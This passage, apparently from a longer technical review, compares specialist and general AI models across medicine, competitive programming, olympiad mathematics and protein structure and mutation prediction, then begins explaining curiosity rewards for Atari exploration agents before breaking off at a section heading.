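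Medicine had a similar history. Around 2020, training small language models such as PubMedBERT on biomedical papers gave them a clear advantage. By 2023 the leading specialist model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it using GPT-4 with better prompts and unchanged parameters.

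Nori and colleagues' method, Medprompt, finds the practice questions most similar to the question being asked and adds them to the prompt, along with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations of them. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. With this method, GPT-4 passed 90% for the first time on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the American medical licensing exam, and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. It also had the best result on all nine medical test sets in the study. Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each set hidden until they had finished designing the prompts, and GPT-4 did slightly better on the hidden questions than on the rest, so they had not simply tuned the prompts to the test.

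The experiment shows that a general model could beat the best specialist medical model of its time. It can't show how much medical training helped Med-PaLM 2, because GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and differed in pretraining data, tuning and prompts. Med-PaLM 2 might have been much better than PaLM 2 and still scored below GPT-4. Medical data also contributed to GPT-4's result, since its prompts included practice questions from the medical tests' own training sets, though GPT-4 was not trained on them for the experiment.

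Isolating the effect of medical training requires comparing a medical model with the general model it started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) makes this comparison for seven medical language models. The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same architecture and size and differ only in the additional medical training, mostly on published papers or medical questions.

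To make the comparison fair, the researchers also chose each model's prompt separately. For every model and test with worked examples, they tried 110 combinations of prompt format and examples on separate questions and kept the best. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the medical model correctly answers 30 that its base model misses, and the base model correctly answers 20 that the medical model misses. The medical model leads by one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the result is a tie.

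| Type of question | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Patients' clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Patients' clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The medical models lost more often than they won in every row. Jeong and colleagues found that the usual practice of choosing one prompt to suit the medical model and ignoring chance made medical training look much more effective than it was.

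Some of the losses had little to do with medical knowledge. When the researchers restricted the models to answering with only a letter, losses on knowledge questions without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. The extra training seems to have made some models worse at answering in the required form, and it may have made others better at it. Without worked examples, two models adapted from Llama 2 70B won most of the clinical-note tests, but their medical data included conversations, and their base model had never learned to follow instructions. With three worked examples, one of the two no longer won any.

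Both models in each pair were also fine-tuned on practice questions for each test. The medical models then did better than the general ones on knowledge questions, by an average of 1.6%, but not on clinical notes.

Most of the added text was public, so the base models had probably already been trained on many of the same medical papers. These results are therefore evidence that training a model again on public medical text adds little, not that a model can be good at medicine without medical data. They also depend on how well each developer carried out the extra training. A medical model may have learned something useful from the papers but score poorly because it can no longer format its answers correctly.

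### When a field's text enters training

More recent experiments suggest that the timing is part of the problem. The data company DatologyAI, in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), compared two ways of using the same specialist text. One trains a model on general web text and then fine-tunes it on the specialist text, which is the normal procedure. The other also mixes the specialist text into pretraining from the start. If a share δ of T pretraining tokens comes from a specialist collection of size U, the model reads that collection

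E = δ × T / U

times before fine-tuning begins. The main models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, and each collection had about 300 million. A 5% share therefore means 33 readings. Fine-tuning stopped when the loss on held-out specialist text began to rise, so both methods got as much as they could from the collection.

| Field | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
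|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The last column compares the small model that was trained early on specialist text with a model three times its size that was trained on that text only in fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the small model did better, which happened only in mathematics. The reductions in loss look small, but accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice mathematics test and by up to 4 on a music theory test. The gains were smallest in chemistry, which the researchers attribute to web text already containing similar material. That would also help explain why public medical papers helped so little when models had already been trained on web text.

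The general text seems to help by preventing overfitting. A model trained only on specialist text starts to memorise it after about five passes. The model with a 5% share had already trained on the music collection 33 times in pretraining, yet it overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. It also forgot less of its general knowledge, because it had less left to learn. Adding general text back during fine-tuning did not remove the advantage of starting early.

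These results favour only a limited focus on one field, since the best mixtures contained at most 5% specialist text. The best share shrank as training runs got longer, because a larger share would have made the model read the same text too often. The experiment shows a clear gain in efficiency and a better final level at every budget tested, but it does not show whether the gap would remain after much longer pretraining.

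It also does not include a model trained only on specialist text. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a model, trained on 60,000 artificial examples of an engineering calculation for shafts. The paper acknowledges that it lacks the most important comparison, with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, and calls the benefit of exclusive training an open question. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) examines an intermediate case, in which several specialist models share one period of general training and are then trained separately. It aims to show that a small amount of shared training is enough, since the fields share basics such as grammar.

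Continued training after pretraining can still help in fields where general models have seen little relevant data. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three general models further on German medical text. The win rate of their adapted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in direct comparisons with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter general model, rose about 3.5-fold. That is a large gain, but the specialist could still be behind, since a rise from 10% to 35%, for example, would be 3.5-fold. The training also damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. Merging models by combining their parameters repaired this, but the adapted models still mixed languages and gave longer answers than before.

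### From o1-ioi to o3

In programming, OpenAI built both a specialist model and a more general successor. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the specialist, o1-ioi, a version of the reasoning model o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. To prepare it, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and its researchers designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

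The procedure divided each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs and 256 test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same output on every input, assuming they solved the subtask in the same way. It ranked the groups with a scoring formula whose weights were tuned on problems from earlier years, then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

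OpenAI also measured each system in simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming website with ratings similar to those in chess.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without reasoning training | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
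| Early version of o3 | 2724 |

Only 134 of the 541 points that separate o1 from the complete o1-ioi system came from the extra training, and the other 407 came from choosing better among the programs the model had written. At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points under the human rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, and finished in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold, so the model had written much better programs than the selection procedure picked.

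OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 without any procedure designed for the contest. The researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of its faster solution.

o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so it must have solved subtasks that none of o1-ioi's submitted programs solved. Better selection therefore cannot fully explain its higher score. o3 had the higher ceiling on these six problems when judged by coverage, the measure used in the debate over reinforcement learning, though the 33-point difference may come from a few subtasks.

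OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace methods designed for one field. The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi does not show that training on programming is unnecessary, because o3's training included programming. o3 also had more reinforcement learning and, in the olympiad test, more recent training data. It was more general than o1-ioi mainly because nobody had built a contest strategy around it.

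Such strategies are still used. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. Their system generates a very large number of programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. Only the software around the model is specialised.

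### Olympiad mathematics

Systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) moved in the same direction. In 2024, two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal (Jurnalul, *Premieră mondială*, 2026). AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems then took two to three days (HotNews.ro, *Premieră*, 2026).

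A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 points, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. This time they used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Google's was a version of its general model Gemini, but the company had given it extra training on theorem-proving and a collection of good solutions to consult.

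In July 2026, two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, got every problem right under the olympiad's official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. The investor Deedy Das then reported full marks for four more systems, which KultureGeek's *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques* (2026) identifies as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a system from the start-up Axiom Math. Jurnalul notes that AI agents graded those four, not the olympiad's organisers, so their scores deserve less confidence.

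The first three of those are general models that people also use for writing and programming. If the grading was right, a model no longer has to specialize in mathematics to get full marks at the olympiad. But the contest can't show whether specialists or general models are better at mathematics, since both can get full marks. The sequence is also not a controlled experiment, because budgets grew and training methods improved each year as the systems became more general.

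### What developers add to general models

A general model can owe its strength in a field to data that its developer deliberately added. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this at an event in April 2026, using chess as his example (transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy, 2026). He said that a large amount of chess data had gone into GPT-4's pretraining, and that the model "improved much more than it would by default", although many people took its improvement over GPT-3.5 as a sign of growing general ability.

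Karpathy described this as public information but gave no source or figures. The ChessBench comparison included a version of GPT-3.5 but left out GPT-4, which had trouble with illegal moves. This also complicates his example. OpenAI tuned the two models differently after pretraining, which may hide what they had learned about chess. A proper test would train GPT-4 twice, once with the chess games and once without them.

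Karpathy claims more broadly that models are best at tasks that a program can check and that "labs care" about. Programming meets both conditions, but making code as short and clear as possible does not, and he found that models were poor at simplifying a small program of his own. He expects that developers could fix such weaknesses, but says they have not yet done so. For tasks outside the areas developers have trained for, he recommends fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning in an environment built for the task.

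In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers improve a model's performance in specialised subjects and tasks. To improve its knowledge of a niche in healthcare or finance, they find or generate a large amount of text about it, remove duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls the process piecemeal and says that people generalise much further from far less text and practice, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

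If Karpathy and Ng are right, a frontier model is strong in many fields partly because its developer gave it specialised training in each of them. The success of general models is then weaker evidence for transfer than it appears. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics failed to improve results on Minerva's physics questions, which also suggests that transfer is limited. Still, one network can combine specialised training in many fields. In DatologyAI's experiments, devoting up to 5% of pretraining to a specialist collection barely affected the model's loss on general text.

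### Where small specialists still lead

Chess is the clearest current case of a small specialist outperforming general models, since even the 9-million-parameter ChessBench network was rated above the language model in that study. The specialist's advantage comes mainly from its data. A network can learn more from an engine's evaluation of every legal move than from records of human games, which are mostly what language models learn chess from. The strongest chess networks also have an architecture designed for the board. Specialist networks for proteins have similar advantages.

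In language tasks, there is much less evidence that specialist models beat today's frontier models. The German medical model was compared with a general model with 24 billion parameters, and DatologyAI's small mathematics model with one of 3 billion. The small financial models beat GPT-4 in 2023, and newer general models may have overtaken them. The financial results still illustrate what can give a specialist its advantage. The program that scored 82.7 at finding names in financial agreements was a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements. The same kind of model scored 17.2 when its training examples came from a general collection. It needed examples labelled the way the test required, but little knowledge of finance.

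A company's own records can give a specialist model a more lasting advantage. Support conversations, legal files and clinical notes aren't in public text, so the developer of a general model can't add them without the owner's consent. A specialist that is no better than a general model can still be cheaper. DatologyAI estimates that pretraining its own 1-billion-parameter model costs more at first than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter model, but becomes cheaper overall once the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use.

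## Protein structure and mutation prediction

Proteins allow a stricter test of specialised models than finance or medicine, because laboratory measurements can show whether a prediction is right. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that affects what it does. Researchers have trained models to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence, and to predict the effects of replacing one amino acid with another. Research on shape prediction shows how much architecture and data each contribute, while mutation prediction gives a clear case of a model improving at its training objective without improving at the task people want it for.

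### What AlphaFold 2 takes in

Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years. By 2021, researchers had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins but knew the sequences of billions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that far outperformed its rivals in 2020 at CASP14, a blind contest on newly measured structures. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

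AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and those of related proteins. It finds the related sequences in databases and aligns them in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a change in the other, so columns that vary together hint at which positions are close in space. The system also uses the measured structures of a few related proteins, if any exist.

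The network's 48 blocks update this table of relatives and a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network uses two sides of each such triangle to update the third. A structure module then places every amino acid in space, using a form of attention that accounts for three-dimensional positions. Finally, the system feeds its result back through the whole network up to three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

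DeepMind first trained an AlphaFold 2 network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. The team used this network to predict structures for about 356,000 other protein sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and the measured structures. Only a quarter of the new network's training examples came from measured structures.

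### What each part contributed

Jumper and colleagues tested how much the related sequences mattered by rerunning the finished system on the CASP14 proteins with fewer databases to search. They measured accuracy in GDT, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the chain is close to its measured position. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points without one large database, 0.7 without another, and 6.1 without both. The two databases overlapped, so each could make up for the loss of the other.

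Scores barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. Accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 relatives and improved little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the relatives to find roughly the right shape but can refine it without them.

Training on measured structures alone gave high accuracy, and adding the network's own predictions to the training data improved it considerably. Those predictions contained no new measurements, but they probably helped because the new network often had to predict the same structure from fewer related sequences or a shorter piece of the protein chain. Language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output improved in a similar way.

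Parts of AlphaFold 2's architecture could often substitute for one another. The model has two mechanisms for updating triangles, and networks with only one were still highly accurate, though less so than networks with both. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), a blog post by one of the AlphaFold 2 paper's reviewers, highlights the more surprising finding that replacing the three-dimensional attention with a much simpler way of producing coordinates made almost no difference as long as recycling stayed on. Removing both lowered accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few relatives. The post also describes recycling as nearly dispensable if the three-dimensional attention remains, whereas Jumper and colleagues say that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy".

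An additional training objective, in which the network fills in hidden entries in the table of related proteins, helped most for proteins with few relatives. According to the blog post, it did not help when a protein had none, because there was nothing to compare.

*Starting at Go*, a commentary on the work, concludes that the mechanisms' contributions largely add up to the whole. That is only roughly true, because when parts do the same job, as the databases do, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Recycling and the three-dimensional attention seem to overlap in the same way.

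Jumper and colleagues argue that building geometry into the network let it learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. Laboratories add new structures so slowly that a less efficient design would also end up less accurate in practice.

### A general transformer for folding

Four years later, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested in *SimpleFold* whether protein folding still needed a specialised architecture. They used ordinary transformer blocks, with no table of related sequences, no table of residue pairs and no triangle updates. They also rotated the training structures at random so that the network would learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein, rather than building that fact into the architecture.

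SimpleFold also has a different objective. Training mixes the correct atom positions x with random noise ε,

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct structure). The network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, it starts with random positions and moves the atoms in many small steps. A second term in the loss penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms.

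The models have between 100 million and 3 billion parameters. The table compares them with earlier systems on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 benchmark and 70 harder ones from CASP14. TM-score measures how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches its real one, with 1 for a perfect match. ESMFold is a specialised folding network that takes its evolutionary information from a protein language model. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers retrained to generate structures from noise.

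| Model | Source of evolutionary information | Generates from noise | TM-score, CAMEO22 | TM-score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Related sequences | No | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | Related sequences | Yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | Language model | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | Language model | Yes | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | Yes | 0.837 | 0.720 |
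| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | Yes | 0.803 | 0.611 |

On the easier proteins, the largest SimpleFold came within 3% of AlphaFold 2. On the harder ones it was 0.125 behind, but its architecture may not be the reason. ESMFold, which has a specialised architecture with a table of pairs like AlphaFold 2's, was even further behind. ESMFold and SimpleFold, unlike AlphaFold 2, don't look up related sequences.

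The objective may account for some of the gap too. AlphaFlow started as AlphaFold 2 and scored 0.105 lower on the harder proteins after it switched to generating structures from noise. Wang and colleagues think these benchmarks favour systems that give a single best answer, because the benchmarks usually contain only one correct structure per protein. Real proteins move, and the generative objective helps predict that movement. Without extra tuning, SimpleFold's estimates of how much different proteins move correlated at 0.44 with detailed physical simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, also generates structures from noise but keeps the table of pairs.

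ESMFlow is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold's architecture because the two models have the same kind of input and objective. SimpleFold did clearly better, though ESMFlow was a retrained version of an existing model and the training data differed. On their own, these scores suggest that a general transformer can predict protein structures about as well as a specialised network when neither has access to related protein sequences.

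SimpleFold's training data complicate that conclusion. The largest model learned from about 160,000 measured structures and nearly 9 million predicted ones, so less than 2% were measured. The predictions came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, whose specialised architectures helped to produce them. Wang and colleagues also used those systems' confidence scores to decide which predictions to keep. Even the final stage of training, on higher-quality data, used about 270,000 AlphaFold predictions alongside the measured structures.

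SimpleFold may therefore have gained design knowledge from its data, as the chess networks gained from Stockfish's search by distillation. AlphaFold 2 had looked up related proteins to make its predictions, so SimpleFold could learn from the results of that search without repeating it. SimpleFold also processes every sequence through ESM2, a 3-billion-parameter language model already trained on a large collection of natural proteins.

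When Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter SimpleFold on measured structures alone and then on successively larger collections of predictions, its final accuracy tended to rise. This fits the idea that SimpleFold borrows design knowledge from the systems that made the predictions, but does not prove it, because AlphaFold 2 also improved by training on its own predictions, when it had no better system to learn from. A decisive experiment would train both architectures on measured structures alone. Until then, SimpleFold is good evidence that a running system can do without specialised parts, but the evidence that researchers could have reached this accuracy without building those parts is weak.

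Larger SimpleFold models were more accurate, especially on the harder proteins. But going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters raised the CASP14 score only from 0.712 to 0.720, even though the largest model also had over four times as many training structures.

### Better at proteins, no better at mutations

ESM2 belongs to a family of protein language models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids, much as masked language models fill in hidden words. Such a model can also score a mutation without ever having trained on measured mutations. The usual score is

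score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability the model gives to each amino acid at that position. A score near zero suggests that the change is harmless, and a strongly negative one suggests that it damages the protein.

Researchers check such scores against deep mutational scanning experiments, in which a lab makes thousands of variants of a protein and measures how well each one works. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, contains 217 of these experiments and millions of mutated sequences, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). Performance is the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, which depends only on the order of the mutations, not the size of their effects. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

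Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, tested six ESM2 models with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters on 154 ProteinGym experiments. Larger models always gave the natural proteins a higher probability, so they were better at their training objective. But the 650-million-parameter model predicted the effects of mutations better than the models with 3 and 15 billion. Hou and colleagues report the same pattern in two other model families. In xTrimoPGLM, the 3-billion-parameter model beats those with 10 and 100 billion, and in ProGen3, the models with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion.

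Pascal Notin reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 post that asked whether protein language models had hit a "scaling wall". *protein lms* (2026) summarises his finding as a plateau in performance after 1 billion parameters and a decline after 5 billion, across several model families. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports that mutation predictions improve fairly steadily from layer to layer in the smaller ESM2 models. Those with 650 million parameters or more already predict well by their middle layers and gain little from later ones.

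In *ProtLingo* (2026), however, larger conventional models generally had the best scores on ProteinGym and on FLIP, another benchmark of protein function. This result and the declines in other comparisons could both be right if performance rises with size up to a point and then falls, and the models in that comparison were below that point.

The benchmark's average is also crude. Alex Carlin objects that ProteinGym combines experiments that test very different things, such as binding, growth and reaction rates, into a single number. Hou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging within five categories of experiment before combining the averages, but a model can still be the best choice for one protein and a poor one for another.

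### How a model can be too sure

Hou and colleagues illustrate the decline with PTEN, a human protein in which about 20% of the measured mutations are damaging. Predictions from the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with the mutations' effects on cell growth and 0.46 with their effects on the protein's stability. The smallest and largest models scored below 0.3 on both.

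The formula for the score helps to explain why. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 0.05, so every mutation scores zero. A moderately confident model might give the original amino acid 0.30, a similar one 0.15 and an unsuitable one 0.003. Mutating to the similar one scores −0.7, and mutating to the unsuitable one scores −4.6. A model that gives the original 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among the other 19 scores every mutation at about −9.9. If it is this confident at every position, its scores can't distinguish positions where the protein tolerates change from those where it doesn't. The largest ESM2 model came close to this on PTEN, giving the original amino acid a probability near 1 at nearly every position.

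Raising the temperature after training to make the model less confident would not help, because it divides every score by the same number, so the ranking of the mutations and the correlation stay the same. The model has to recover the differences between positions from another source.

Across the 154 experiments, performance followed a bell curve, peaking when a model gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Near that value, all sizes of ESM2 did about equally well, but larger models tend to exceed it for more proteins. The decline above the peak affected only the models' ability to tell which positions matter. When Hou and colleagues compared the 19 possible replacements at a single position, models did better the more confident they were.

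A natural explanation is that the models learn ancestry as well as function. Related proteins share some amino acids because the protein fails without them, and others because too little time has passed since their common ancestor for them to change. Training rewards a model for learning both kinds of similarity, since both help it fill in a hidden amino acid, but only the first kind shows whether a mutation would do damage.

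Hou and colleagues' results support this explanation only in part. Proteins with more relatives in the training data tended to get higher probabilities. But an excess of relatives did not explain the poor performance at high probabilities, and some proteins with few relatives got high probabilities too. Chance also affected the probabilities. Five copies of an older model, ESM1v, had the same design and data but different random seeds, and for one protein the typical probability was 0.33 in one copy and 0.10 in another.

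They therefore argue more broadly that model size, training data and chance can all push a model's probabilities away from the pattern of conservation in a protein's relatives, which makes its mutation predictions worse. The evidence is mostly correlational. A direct test would change a model's confidence in a protein while keeping the model's size and training data the same, as the different seeds of ESM1v did by accident.

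### Relatives, structures and measurements

Adding information about a protein's relatives seems to correct the errors about which positions matter. EVE, for example, is a small model trained separately on each protein's relatives, and its performance does not follow the bell curve. In 122 experiments that clearly separated harmless from damaging mutations, Hou and colleagues counted how many of the 19 possible replacements at each position were damaging. The table gives the average count for the 10% of positions where each model was most confident in the natural amino acid, and for the 10% where it was least confident. A model that identifies important positions should have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second.

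| Model | What it uses | Damaging replacements, most confident tenth | Damaging replacements, least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 8 million parameters | Sequence | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | Sequence | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| ESM3 | Sequence and structure | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| ESM-IF1 | Structure | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| MSA Transformer | Related sequences, after training on many families | 11.7 | 2.5 |
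| EVE | Related sequences from one family | 12.8 | 1.6 |

ESM2's largest model has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as its smallest, but that increase improved the separation much less than using a protein's relatives did. EVE's advantage also limits how much shared ancestry can explain, because the sequences EVE learns from share ancestors too. Before using a general model on a protein, Hou and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities at each position with those from the protein's relatives, and trusting the model only if the correlation is at least about 0.5.

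Mutations deep inside a protein tend to destabilise it, while those on the surface usually do less harm. Models that take structure as an input are better at recognising buried positions, so they are particularly useful for predicting stability. They still follow the bell curve, so structure does not remove the problem of overconfidence. According to *protein lms*, the leading methods on ProteinGym combine structure with related sequences, and even very simple combinations outperform language models with billions of parameters. More data of another kind does not necessarily help. Evo and Evo 2, which were trained on genetic sequences, are near the bottom of the leaderboard.

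In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) trained the ProGen3 models, the largest of which has 46 billion parameters and learned from 1.5 trillion amino acids. When they tuned the models on laboratory data, the larger ones improved more, both at predicting the effects of mutations and at generating proteins. Hou and colleagues expect this, because a tuned model no longer has to express its prediction as a ratio of two probabilities. The larger models had apparently learned something useful about mutations that the standard score did not capture. The measured limit therefore came partly from the method of getting an answer from the model, as it did with Codex, which often wrote a correct program but could not pick it out.

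In laboratory tests, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that larger ProGen3 models could generate working proteins from a much wider range of families. A developer who wants new proteins may therefore have good reason to train a larger model, even if a smaller one would be better at scoring mutations.

Adding more sequences of the same kind may also help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compared models trained on yearly snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and the paper found no sign that the gains had run out. The trend differed between models that were trained on measured effects and models that were not.

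None of these remedies has much improved how well models rank different amino acid replacements at a single position. No model evaluated on ProteinGym, including those that use related sequences and structure, has an average correlation above 0.3 on that part of the task. Current models are much better at predicting which positions in a protein will tolerate a change.

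## Curiosity rewards in game-playing agents

The protein models, like most of the models discussed so far, learned from data that people or other programs had collected. An agent in a video game collects its own data, because what it sees next depends on what it does. If it never reaches some part of the game, it can't learn to play that part, however good its network is. Curiosity rewards are meant to solve this problem, and researchers have tested them most thoroughly on Atari games.

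### A reward that random play rarely finds

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of traps, with 24 rooms on the first level. To earn the first points, the player must climb ladders and get past a moving skull to reach a key in the first room. Burda, Edwards and colleagues explain in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that later rewards can be hundreds of moves apart even in perfect play.

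An agent that learns only from its score has to start by acting at random. An Atari joystick with its button allows 18 actions, so random play would produce one exact sequence of 20 actions about once in 10^25 tries. The key is much easier to reach because many different sequences lead to it. According to Burda and colleagues, a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

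The chance of getting through several rooms in one life is the product of the chances for each room. Suppose each life lasts 100 steps and random play leaves the first room once in 3 million steps. That is once in 30,000 lives. If the second room is equally hard, random play gets through both rooms in one of every 900 million lives, or once in 90 billion steps. The main training runs in the same paper lasted about 490 million steps.

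Learning improves these odds, since an agent that has found the key a few times can learn to fetch it reliably and explore from there. Agents with no special exploration method can reliably reach about 2,500 points, but they stall early, partly because they explore less as they learn. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent takes the action it rates highest, except in a small share ε of steps, when it acts at random. If ε is 1%, the chance that its next five actions are all random is 1 in 10 billion, so it will almost never make a long detour from what it already does.

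### Four ways to reward novelty

A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it scores. The agent trains on

r = r_game + β × r_int

where r_game is the reward from the game, r_int is the intrinsic reward and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The methods differ in how they compute r_int.

The simplest uses N(s), the number of times the agent has been in situation s:

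r_int = 1/√N(s)

This bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. But exact counts are little use in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their method uses a density model, which gives every possible screen a probability. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

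N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.01 and ρ′ is 0.011, N̂ is about 10. If ρ′ is 0.02, the model learned much more from the screen, so N̂ is about 1 and the bonus is about three times as large. Because the model generalises between similar screens, a room can become familiar even though the enemies in it keep moving.

Another option is to reward surprise. Deepak Pathak and colleagues described the best-known version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). One network reduces each screen s to a short list of numbers, φ(s). A second network looks at these numbers for two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took in between. This training encourages φ to keep whatever the agent can affect and ignore the rest. A third network predicts the next list of numbers, φ̂, from the current one and the chosen action. The bonus is the squared error of that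 prediction:

r_int = ‖φ̂(s_next) − φ(s_next)‖²

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, doesn't predict the future at all. A network f, whose random parameters never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent meets. The bonus is

r_int = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

f̂ can reproduce these arbitrary numbers well only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

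Learning progress, an idea from Schmidhuber's early work, rewards improvement instead of error:

r_int = e_before − e_after

A curiosity reward can be based on how much the model's error on an event falls after the model learns from a new observation. Events that the model already predicts well, or can't learn to predict, produce no reward. However, measuring this improvement in a large system takes a lot of computation.

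### The noisy television

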